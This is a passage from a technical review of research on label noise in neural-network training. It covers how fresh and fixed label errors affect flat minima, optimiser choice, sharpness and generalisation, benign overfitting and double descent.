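where B is the number of examples in a batch. For small steps, the penalty is a quarter of the total curvature, which matches the valley calculation above. Larger steps, more label noise and smaller batches all strengthen it. When the steps are larger, the penalty also falls more heavily on the sharpest directions. At a step size of 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.256 instead of 0.25, but one with curvature 18 contributes 11.5 instead of 4.5. The proof also covers momentum and classification losses. Its bound on the number of steps grows steeply with the precision required, by up to 64 times when the permitted gradient is halved.

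According to Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, these proofs still could not follow training for the roughly 1/η² steps that the full drift takes. Li, Wang and Arora were the first to do that, in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They found that with label noise the drift follows a smooth, predictable path along the exact fits. For the squared-weight model, they reduced the number of examples needed from order r² to order r ln d, where r is the number of relevant inputs and d is the total number of inputs. With 50 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is a reduction from 2,500 to about 460, up to constant factors.

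*Label Noise (Stochastic) Gradient Descent Implicitly Solves the Lasso for Quadratic Parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) shows that training a squared-weight model with label noise implicitly solves the lasso, a form of regression with an explicit regulariser. For those models, an engineer could therefore get the same benefit by using the lasso on clean labels.

### Label flips when most of the input is irrelevant

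Huang and colleagues proved their result on label flips for artificial images with two patches. One contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other contains random numbers that are unrelated to the label and stay the same throughout training. The two patches appear in random order.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the pattern, as a vector, divided by the typical length of the random patch. The theorem requires it to be at most about 1/√n for n training images, so with 200 images the random patch is at least about 14 times as long as the pattern. The number of pixels d must be at least about n². With that many pixels, the random patches of different images are nearly orthogonal, so each one identifies its image. A network can therefore fit every label by memorising the random patches and ignoring the pattern.

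The small two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to both patches, and only its first layer is trainable. Gradient descent uses all the images at every step. In the noisy version, each label flips with probability p at each step, independently of every other flip.

Huang and colleagues split each filter into a part that responds to the pattern and parts that respond to the random patches in individual images. Under plain gradient descent, the random-patch parts grow much faster because those patches are so much longer. Once these parts fit the labels, the gradient is nearly zero, so the pattern part stops growing while it is still tiny. The error on new images is therefore at least 24%, however low the training loss.

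With flips, both parts grow at first. However, once the network has memorised an image, a correct label barely pushes it further, while a flipped label pushes it back hard. Memorisation therefore hovers around a moderate level. Every image shares the pattern, so flips on different images largely cancel in the pattern part, which keeps growing until it decides the predictions. The error on new images is then at most

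2 exp(−Cd/n²)

for some constant C, and this vanishes as d becomes large compared with n². Reaching it takes more steps than plain gradient descent takes to fit the training labels.

With label flips, the training loss never approaches zero, so the network is not drifting along exact fits. An's argument about the average loss doesn't apply either, because flips change where the average loss is lowest. On average, flips are equivalent to label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels such as "90% dog, 10% cat". Huang and colleagues note that flips and smoothing can still follow different paths in training, but their experiments compare flips only with plain gradient descent. Label smoothing might therefore provide some of the benefit without randomness.

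In a simulation with 200 images, 2,000 pixels per patch and a label flip rate of 10%, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. The theorem requires the number of pixels per patch to be on the order of the number of images squared, here 40,000, so the effect seems to extend beyond the conditions of the proof. Flip rates of 30% and 40% also helped.

Huang and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, on 1,000 real images from CIFAR-10 for 5,000 epochs, with random noise added to the images' fine detail. They compared training with and without flipping 20% of the labels at each step. Flipping labels gave higher test accuracy at every level of image noise, and the gap widened as the images got noisier. These conditions favour label noise, because there were only 100 images per class, training was very long, and every step used the full dataset,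 which removes the randomness of small batches.

### Adam and networks with two trained layers

Most large models today, including language models, are trained with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Li and colleagues proved that this changes which flat solutions training with label noise reaches. SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights, whereas Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of those curvatures.

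In the example with two squared weights, Adam's penalty is √(4β₁) + √(16β₂), which is 2.8 for the fit (2, 0), 4.8 for the minimum-norm fit (0.4, 0.8) and 4 for (0, 1). Both sparse fits now have a lower penalty than the minimum-norm fit, so the preference for sparse rules is stronger than with SGD. Li and colleagues tested this on a problem with 10,000 inputs, 50 of them relevant. With Adam, the test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while with SGD it fell more gradually as the number of examples increased.

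They then tried deep matrix factorisation, which is similar to matrix sensing but multiplies several matrices together. The true solution has low rank, which SGD's penalty favours and Adam's does not. With the same data and label noise, Adam ended with a higher test error than SGD, both with two layers and with five. Even in simple models, then, the effect of fresh label noise on generalisation depends on whether the optimiser's version of flatness suits the problem.

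In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what label noise does earlier in training, using a very wide network in which each neuron has a set of input weights and one output weight. Without noise, such a network can fit its data while each weight barely moves from its random starting value. Networks in this "lazy regime" tend to generalise less well because they learn no new features. Label noise makes the output weights fluctuate. Each fluctuation reduces the squared length of a neuron's input weights by about the square of the change in its output weight, a rule much like the one for u² − v². The input weights shrink, and the network leaves the lazy regime. In a second phase, the neurons turn towards the true rule. The proof of this phase assumes that the weights are already small and that the noise is off.

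In one experiment, flipping a fresh 5%, 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, another standard image network, by around 1.5 percentage points. The comparison runs used neither weight decay nor momentum. The gain is similar to the 1.3 points that weight decay gave one of the networks in 2016 experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. Label noise also shrinks the first-layer weights, so it may improve accuracy partly in the same way as weight decay.

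### How closely real training meets the conditions

Most of these proofs use squared loss, and the theorems about flatness describe a network that has already fitted its training set almost exactly and then trains for a long time. The drift takes on the order of B/(η²σ²) steps. With batches of one example, a step size of 0.1 and label errors of size 0.1, that is about 10,000 steps. With a step size of 0.001, it is about 100 million. A language model that makes a single pass over its text never comes close to an exact fit, so these theorems do not apply to it. Li and colleagues also say that their analysis of Adam cannot handle weight decay, which engineers commonly use with Adam. No theorem described above shows that label noise improves a network with well-tuned weight decay.

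The noise also has to be fresh. If the label in the two-weight network is fixed at 1.1 instead of the correct 1, the network memorises the error by settling on weights with uv = 1.1. Then e is zero and the drift stops, so the error brings no benefit.

Frozen errors can, however, regularise in the same way as fresh ones if they contradict each other and so prevent an exact fit. Blanc and colleagues note that fresh errors of +δ or −δ are equivalent to ordinary SGD on a fixed dataset that contains every example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. For example, the two-weight network cannot fit both a copy labelled 1.1 and a copy labelled 0.9. Whichever copy SGD draws, e is about 0.1 in size, and the weights keep drifting towards balance.

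This is the closest link between the theorems and real datasets, which contain conflicting copies when, for example, two annotators give the same photograph different labels. However, the equivalence requires such a pair for every example, with errors that cancel. It also requires SGD to draw the copies separately, because gradient descent on the whole dataset would average the two labels at every step, leaving no noise to cause a drift. Blanc and colleagues suggest that any data hard enough to keep SGD's updates large for a long time might have a similar effect, but they leave this to future work.

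## Evidence on whether flat solutions generalise better

Fresh label noise makes the weights drift towards flat solutions. This drift helps only if flat solutions predict new examples better than sharp ones, which researchers have disputed for decades. Part of the confusion comes from the word "smoothing", which can mean three things.

It can mean a smoother learned function, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Fresh input noise produces this through Bishop's slope penalty.

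It can also mean an averaged loss surface. Suppose the computer adds small random numbers of variance s² to the weights before it measures the loss. Training then lowers the average loss around θ, which is about

L(θ) + (s²/2) × total curvature at θ

Adding noise to the weights raises the loss at sharp minima more than at flat ones. Noisy data does not add noise to the weights, so it does not have this effect.

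Finally, it can mean selecting flat regions of the loss surface without changing the surface's shape, as fresh label noise does with squared loss.

A wrong label that stays fixed throughout training generally does none of these things. It changes the loss surface and which solution fits the training data exactly, but it does not necessarily make the surface smoother.

### The case for flatness

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays about the same. They argued that such a minimum takes less information to describe. Suppose a weight lies between −8 and 8, and we record it by repeatedly halving the interval, using one bit each time to note which half contains the weight. Four bits are enough if the network tolerates an error of 1 in that weight, but it can take ten if the network tolerates an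 error of only 1/64. A flat minimum therefore corresponds to a simpler network, and simpler networks tend to overfit less.

In one experiment, networks were trained on 200 points, about 5% of them labelled with the wrong class. The test points were noisy too, so no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks averaged 1.2 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with an algorithm that searches for flat minima averaged less than 0.1 points above it. The ordinary networks had kept adjusting their weights to fit the mislabelled points. In this experiment the mislabelling, which stayed fixed during training, harmed generalisation, and flatness protected against it.

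In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) linked flatness to the randomness of SGD. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was at least 98% in every case, but test accuracy was between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points higher with small batches. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the final weights. On CIFAR-100, one network scored 63.1% with small batches, with a sharpness of 13, and 57.8% with large batches, with a sharpness of 422. They concluded that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

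However, batch size affects more than flatness. On CIFAR's 50,000 training images, batches of 256 give about 195 updates per epoch and the large batches give 10. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to the number of updates and closed it completely by adjusting that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small batches also moved the weights further from their starting point. Keskar and colleagues narrowed the gap with methods such as data augmentation, but the solutions remained relatively sharp, so accuracy can improve without a matching improvement in flatness.

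Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, provides stronger evidence because it searches for flat solutions directly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximately minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights instead of the loss at a single point.

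SAM computes two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs on CIFAR. SAM still reduced the CIFAR-100 error of a wide residual network from 16.1% to 12.8%. For a more heavily regularised network, the error fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, SAM reduced the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%, and both runs used weight decay and label smoothing. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the curvature in the steepest direction from about 24 to 1.

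SAM achieved these gains even in networks that already used other regularisers. It perturbs the weights rather than the data. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, SGD reached 84.8% accuracy and SAM reached 95.1%. As in the 1997 experiment, searching for flat solutions protected the network from errors that stayed fixed during training.

### The objection from rescaling

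The network with two weights, u and v, computes the same function at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1). But u² + v², the flatness measure that label noise lowers, is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1). A high value therefore does not imply poor generalisation.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that ordinary networks have the same problem. Most use ReLU units, which output positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into a layer of these units by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The paper proved that such rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large. Defining flatness as the size of the low-loss region also fails, because every minimum is then infinitely flat. In the two-weight network, the weights whose product is within 1% of 1 form a thin, endless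 strip with infinite area.

This objection shows that sharp solutions can generalise, but it does not show that flat ones can fail to generalise. Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that rescaling can raise the curvature without limit but cannot lower it below its value for balanced layers. In the two-weight network, u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|, which depends only on the function the network computes. Label noise moves the weights towards balance, so the relevant comparison is between the flattest versions of different functions.

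Another reply is to use a measure that rescaling cannot change, such as adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, this multiplies each squared gradient by the square of its weight, which gives u²v² + v²u². The result is 2 for every pair of weights whose product is 1, including (4, 0.25) and (1, 1).

### Correlations in modern networks

Foret and colleagues cite a large study by Jiang and others that compared 40 complexity measures and found that a sharpness measure correlated best with generalisation. That study used convolutional networks and small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness mostly on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They measured its relationship with test error using a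 rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper models always have higher error and −1 if they always have lower error.

- Among 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, sharpness did not predict ImageNet error. On drawings and other unusual images, the flatter models did consistently worse.
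- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation was at most 0.04, even on a test where their error ranged from 45% to 95%.

A plausible explanation for the CLIP result is that large step sizes lead to flatter solutions but also alter more of the pretrained knowledge that helps the model with unfamiliar images. Sharpness may therefore reflect the step size, and large steps help in some settings and hurt in others.

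To check whether transformers or large datasets were responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the networks, however, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The flattest models also did not consistently generalise best, so the weaker claim that flatness is sufficient failed too.

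They used a simple model to show why no single measure works for all data. Each coefficient in the model is the product of two weights, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. With suitable scaling, average sharpness is the sum of the |βⱼ| and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βⱼ|. The coefficients (3, 0) have a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while (2, 2) have a sum of 4 and a maximum of 2. So (3, 0) is flatter by average sharpness, and (2, 2) is flatter by worst-case sharpness. Average sharpness is more useful if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is more useful if it uses many about equally.

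Experiments that deliberately change flatness support the view that flat solutions generalise better. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes experiments on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training set. Relative flatness, a measure designed to withstand rescaling, consistently predicted when this would happen, and penalising flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation between trained models, though grokking is an unusual situation. The experiments also concern relative flatness, whereas the theorems about label noise concern ordinary curvature.

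### Flat solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest exact fits always generalise. In their task, each input is a list of numbers that are +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The experiments used 30 inputs, 28 of them irrelevant, and 100 training examples. The answer depended on small details of a two-layer network:

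| Network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is an adjustable constant that sets the threshold at which a unit switches on. With biases, a network can have a separate unit for each training example that switches on only for that example. This network outputs the right label on all 100 training examples and zero on the other billion or so possible inputs. Another network that fits the training data exactly uses four units to compute the product correctly on every input. In both networks, exactly one unit is active for each training example, and the squared-gradient measure is 2√31, or about 11.1. This is the lowest value possible for an exact fit, so flatness does not favour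 the correct rule over memorisation.

In networks with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. Its performance on new examples started to decline after 4,000 epochs. In theory, label noise and this version of SAM both lower the total curvature, so label noise could fail in the same way, although Wen and colleagues did not test it. With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalised even though equally flat memorising ones existed. Flatness alone cannot explain that success, so SAM's results on real images are also weaker evidence that flatter solutions generalise better.

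The choice of loss matters too. Qiao and Wang studied two-layer ReLU networks with a single input. With squared loss, earlier work had proved that flat solutions of such networks cannot overfit. Classifiers usually train with logistic loss or its extension to many classes, and there the guarantee fails. For a label of +1 or −1, the curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the output f is

p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ)

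This is 0.25 when f is 0 and about 0.00005 when f is 10. A network can therefore make its loss surface flat by becoming very confident. For any labels on n evenly spaced points, Qiao and Wang constructed a network that fits every label with confidence γ and whose largest curvature is at most of order

(n²γ + 1)e⁻ᵞ

As γ grows, this bound approaches zero even if many labels are wrong. Flatness still limits how sharply the function can bend between regions where the network is uncertain, and Qiao and Wang proved good generalisation there under further assumptions. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach the overconfident solutions, especially with many examples.

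Flipping labels at random each time an example is used would prevent this kind of false flatness. If each label flips with probability 0.1, the average logistic loss is lowest at an output of ln 9, or about 2.2, and greater confidence increases the loss. Wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training don't limit confidence in this way, because the network can fit them exactly.

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews the theorems showing that flat solutions generalise better in a few specific settings, such as two-layer ReLU networks. It concludes that the guarantees are still sensitive to rescaling and are loose for arbitrary networks.

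### When label noise leads to sharper solutions

Even the link from noise to flatness has exceptions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied networks with several outputs and no activation functions, for which they could calculate exactly how sharp the final solution is. They started from earlier results that SGD with small steps favours solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. If output k has independent label noise of variance σₖ², the fluctuation and the sharpness at an exact fit to the true rule are

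fluctuation = Σ σₖ²‖∇fₖ‖²
sharpness = Σ ‖∇fₖ‖²

both averaged over the inputs. With one output, the two are proportional, so reducing the fluctuation also makes the solution flatter. Xu and colleagues say that the earlier theorems on label noise cover only this case. With several outputs, the two agree only if every output is equally noisy. Otherwise, SGD makes the noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights at the cost of making the quiet ones more sensitive.

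Their formula gives the size of this effect. For a two-layer network trained to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, the flattest exact fit has a sharpness of 8, and SGD reaches it when both outputs have equal noise. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, the final sharpness is 18.7, and if it has a hundred times, the final sharpness is about 146.

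In experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpening stopped. They suggest that the same imbalance occurs in language models, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their formula covers label errors that stay fixed during training as well as newly drawn ones, provided the network cannot fit the errors exactly. It assumes small steps, and larger ones might weaken the effect. In the linear model, the flat and sharp solutions compute the same function, so the extra sharpness does not affect generalisation.

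## Theory and experiments on wrong labels that stay in the dataset

Most wrong labels in real datasets stay the same throughout training. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) notes that even standard benchmarks contain such errors, including CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Networks trained on data like this often work well, but simple arithmetic explains most of that success without assuming that the errors have a regularising effect.

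### The arithmetic of tolerance

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and 40% of its labels have been changed at random to other classes. Among the pictures of dogs, 60% still have the label "dog", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 4.4%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will recognise dogs correctly. The right label stays the most common until the error rate reaches 90%, when all ten labels are equally frequent.

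The errors do have a cost in data. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and one input x that averages μ in the first class and −μ in the second, with variance 1 in each. A simple way to learn which sign of x goes with which class is to average xy over n training examples. With clean labels the result is μ on average, with a random error of variance about 1/n if the signal μ is weak. If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped, those examples contribute −μ instead, so the average shrinks to (1 − 2ρ)μ while the random error stays about the same size. Restoring the original ratio of signal to error takes

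1/(1 − 2ρ)²

times as many examples. That is 1.6 times for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%. If someone found the wrong 20% and deleted them, 1.25 times as many examples would be enough. A wrong label costs more than a missing one because it also cancels out a right one.

### Experiments with random labels

In the best-known experiments on wrong labels that stay in the dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained networks that memorised CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. They repeated the test on ImageNet, with about a million images and random labels from 1,000 classes. Without adjusting the training settings, they got the network to fit 95.2% of the labels, and it still fitted about 90% with explicit regularisers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets such results as evidence that the networks' good generalisation on real data does not come from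 an inability to fit anything complicated.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, from none to all. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, but their error on new images rose steadily with the noise to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

Arpit and colleagues studied the order in which networks learn clean and wrong labels. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out examples. This accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they memorised the wrong labels. This is the usual argument for early stopping, or ending training near the peak. However, the peak was lower in noisier datasets, so stopping there did not recover all the lost accuracy.

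*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a similar sequence occurs in a small convolutional network trained on artificial data. The network first fits all the clean examples but not the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the mislabelled ones too, and its predictions on new data get worse.

Networks do not always learn the right labels before memorising the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with random wrong answers in part of the training set. They used the whole training set at every step (full-batch training). The networks memorised the wrong answers slightly sooner than they learned the right ones, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient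 than a right one under full-batch training.

Liu and Lu also found that a network can learn a rule even when its answers don't show it. After training with 80% wrong answers, their networks did badly on new sums, but the weights of each unit contained a wave pattern across the 113 numbers, much like the known exact solution for a similar network. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The other frequencies held most of the memorised errors, which had interfered with the rule. The networks could learn the rule because, even at 80% noise, the right answer is far more common (20%) than any single wrong one (0.7%).

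*To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that, with less noise, such networks can memorise their corrupted answers and still reach nearly 100% accuracy on new sums. At best, the errors in these experiments did no harm. Weight decay and dropout let them tolerate more corruption, and with enough of either the networks stopped memorising the wrong answers.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* demonstrates the most extreme tolerance of wrong labels. Its experiments added randomly labelled examples without removing any clean ones.

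| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST case, only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. Most of the added examples were copies of the same images with conflicting labels, so no network could have fitted them all. A check with different images gave essentially the same accuracy.

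The amount of data required was close to what the inverse-square rule predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of examples rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The share of reliably clean labels fell from 1/11 to 1/51, for which the rule predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

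Larger batches made training more robust to wrong labels, probably because the gradients from random labels cancel when averaged over more examples. Mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about half as much as mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. Pure static with random labels had no appreciable effect, because a network can easily keep inputs that look nothing like the real ones separate.

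### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

What happens to a model that fits every wrong label exactly, as the dataset grows without limit? Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish three outcomes:

- Overfitting is benign if the error on new examples approaches the lowest possible value.
- It is tempered if the error settles above that value but below the error of guessing.
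- It is catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing, or if the squared error of a regression grows without limit.

Nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, is a simple tempered case. If 10% of the training labels are flipped at random and the data are plentiful, the nearest example has the wrong label 10% of the time, so the error against clean test labels is about 10%. More data bring the neighbour closer but do not make its label more reliable. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves, in terms of information, that the method passes on exactly as much label noise as it stores.

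Taking a vote among several neighbours reduces the error. With three neighbours, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the labels are, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With five neighbours, the error is about 0.9%. The error stays above zero for any fixed number of neighbours, but falls to zero if that number grows slowly with the dataset. Voting does better because it no longer reproduces each training label exactly.

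Neural networks trained to an exact fit behave much like a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with various flip rates and dataset sizes. As the datasets grew, the test error levelled off above zero, and each extra percentage point of wrong labels added about a point of error. On photographs of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped at the best moment came close to benign overfitting, with low error even at sizeable noise levels, while those trained to an exact fit were again tempered.

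The timing was clearer in a simpler task, where the correct output was always 1 and the labels had random errors. The network's predictions were nearly perfect early in training. They got worse once the training loss fell below the loss that perfect predictions would have on the noisy labels, because the network could only reduce it further by fitting the label errors.

Theory gives formulas for the test error of kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and describes very wide networks under some conditions. Mallinar and colleagues found that any fixed ridge penalty above zero, a form of explicit regularisation, removes the harm from label noise as the training set grows. Without a penalty, the outcome depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, which roughly means how strongly it favours simple patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional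 to i^−α, with α above 1, and the label noise has variance σ², the test error against noisy labels approaches ασ², compared with a lowest possible error of σ². For one common kernel, α is (d + 1)/d for data with d dimensions, so the excess error is 10% of the noise variance when d is 10. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, which their simulations support.

Overfitting can also be benign without a regulariser, in the right conditions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. They proved that label noise with variance σ² adds an error of about

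σ²(k/n + n/R)

up to constant factors. Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is the effective number of directions in which they vary only slightly. If those slight variations are all the same size, R is simply how many there are. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 slight ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 5,000 slight ones it is 0.21. The fit stores the errors in the many slight directions, where they barely affect predictions, just as random columns absorbed them in the earlier work on ridge regression. The slight directions must also have little variance in total, or the fit will distort the true rule.

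"Benign" here means only that noisier labels can become harmless. They can never become useful in Bartlett and colleagues' model, because the added error is proportional to σ² and has a proven lower bound of the same form. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the data to have many more dimensions than there are examples.

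### Label noise and double descent

Test error can fall as a network grows past the size at which it can memorise wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with wrong labels drawn once and kept throughout training. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could only just fit the training set, and then fell again. This pattern is called double descent.

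Label noise made the peak in test error larger. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error only plateaued at that network size, and adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), the peak for a five-layer network rose as label noise increased from zero to 10% and then 20%. The peak also moved towards larger networks, since wrong labels take more capacity to fit.

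Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n = 100 examples and p independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. Label noise of variance σ² adds an expected error of σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1. When p is above n + 1 and the model uses the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1).

| Number of inputs | Error added by label noise |
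|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² |
| 90 | 10σ² |
| 98 | 98σ² |
| 110 | 11σ² |
| 200 | 1.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² |

Near 100 inputs, the only way to fit the labels needs huge coefficients to reproduce every small error. With 1,000 inputs there are many ways, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads the errors over many of them. (A model with more inputs than examples also misses part of the true rule, which is a separate source of error.) Nakkiran and colleagues offer the same explanation for deep networks, though they call a full understanding an open problem. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) describes a "final ascent" under label noise, in which the test loss can rise again after the second descent as networks get wider still.

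In the second descent, error falls as networks get larger while the label noise stays the same, so it does not show that memorising wrong labels improves a network. In the linear model, less noise means lower error at every size.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern during training. With label noise, the test error of a large network could fall, rise as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fall again as training continued. In some runs the error ended lower than its first minimum, so early stopping is not always best. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the rise and second fall occur only above a critical amount of label noise.

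Double descent can occur without added label noise. Networks trained on the standard CIFAR-100 labels also show a peak, which *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) attributes to the complexity of the dataset.

### Whether frozen errors ever improve a model

There is a proof that they can, for linear classifiers. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, start from the fact that flipping a label with probability ρ is the same as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2ρ. For any classifier f chosen without looking at the flips, the average training loss is therefore

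(1 − 2ρ) × [clean loss + λR(f)], where λ = 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ)

and R(f) is the loss that f would have on coin-toss labels. Confident predictions do badly on coin tosses, so R penalises confidence. At a flip rate of 10%, λ is 0.25.

The penalty matters most when a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Logistic loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it further. The weights grow without limit, and any mistake on a new example becomes extremely costly. A few flipped labels stop this growth. Lee and Barber proved that, with d inputs and n examples, the loss on new data exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times

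√ρ + √(d ln n / n)/√ρ

The √ρ term is the harm from the penalty, and the other term is the random error that the penalty helps control. The bound is lowest when ρ equals √(d ln n / n). Ignoring constants, that is about 10% for 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, and about 1% for 10 inputs and a million examples. The useful amount of noise shrinks as the dataset grows, as it does for input noise in linear regression.

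Frozen errors do act as a regulariser here, but the result does not carry over easily to deep networks. A linear classifier with few inputs cannot fit the individual flips, so over many examples they act almost like newly drawn ones. Training fits a large network to the particular flips in its dataset, so the average over flips no longer describes its loss. The comparison is also with an unregularised classifier. Weight decay would also stop the weights from growing, and label smoothing gives exactly the penalty R without any wrong labels. Lee and Barber add that when regularisation is less critical, the best flip rate may be zero.

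*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) describes another linear case. Flipping a fixed share of the training labels made a classifier more accurate on inputs altered to mislead it, because the flips kept it from reaching an exact fit that handled such inputs poorly. The paper explicitly does not recommend label noise for this purpose.

No controlled study up to late 2026 appears to have found that random frozen label errors raise accuracy on ordinary test data for deep networks trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues, Arpit and colleagues, and Mallinar and colleagues all found that results after training got worse as noise increased. *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (2019) found the same with medical images, where the score fell from 0.924 as more labels were flipped before training. The positive results for neural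 networks come from other set-ups, such as the fresh flips that Huang and colleagues studied. Another is pretraining on random labels before training on real ones, which *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found could help or hurt.

The amount of data explains one apparent exception. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), a residual network did better when trained on a large, noisy collection of images than on the clean CIFAR-10 training set. Replacing a growing share of the clean images with noisy ones improved accuracy when ten noisy images were added for each clean one removed, because the total number of correct labels went up. With fewer noisy images per clean one removed, accuracy fell as the noise increased.

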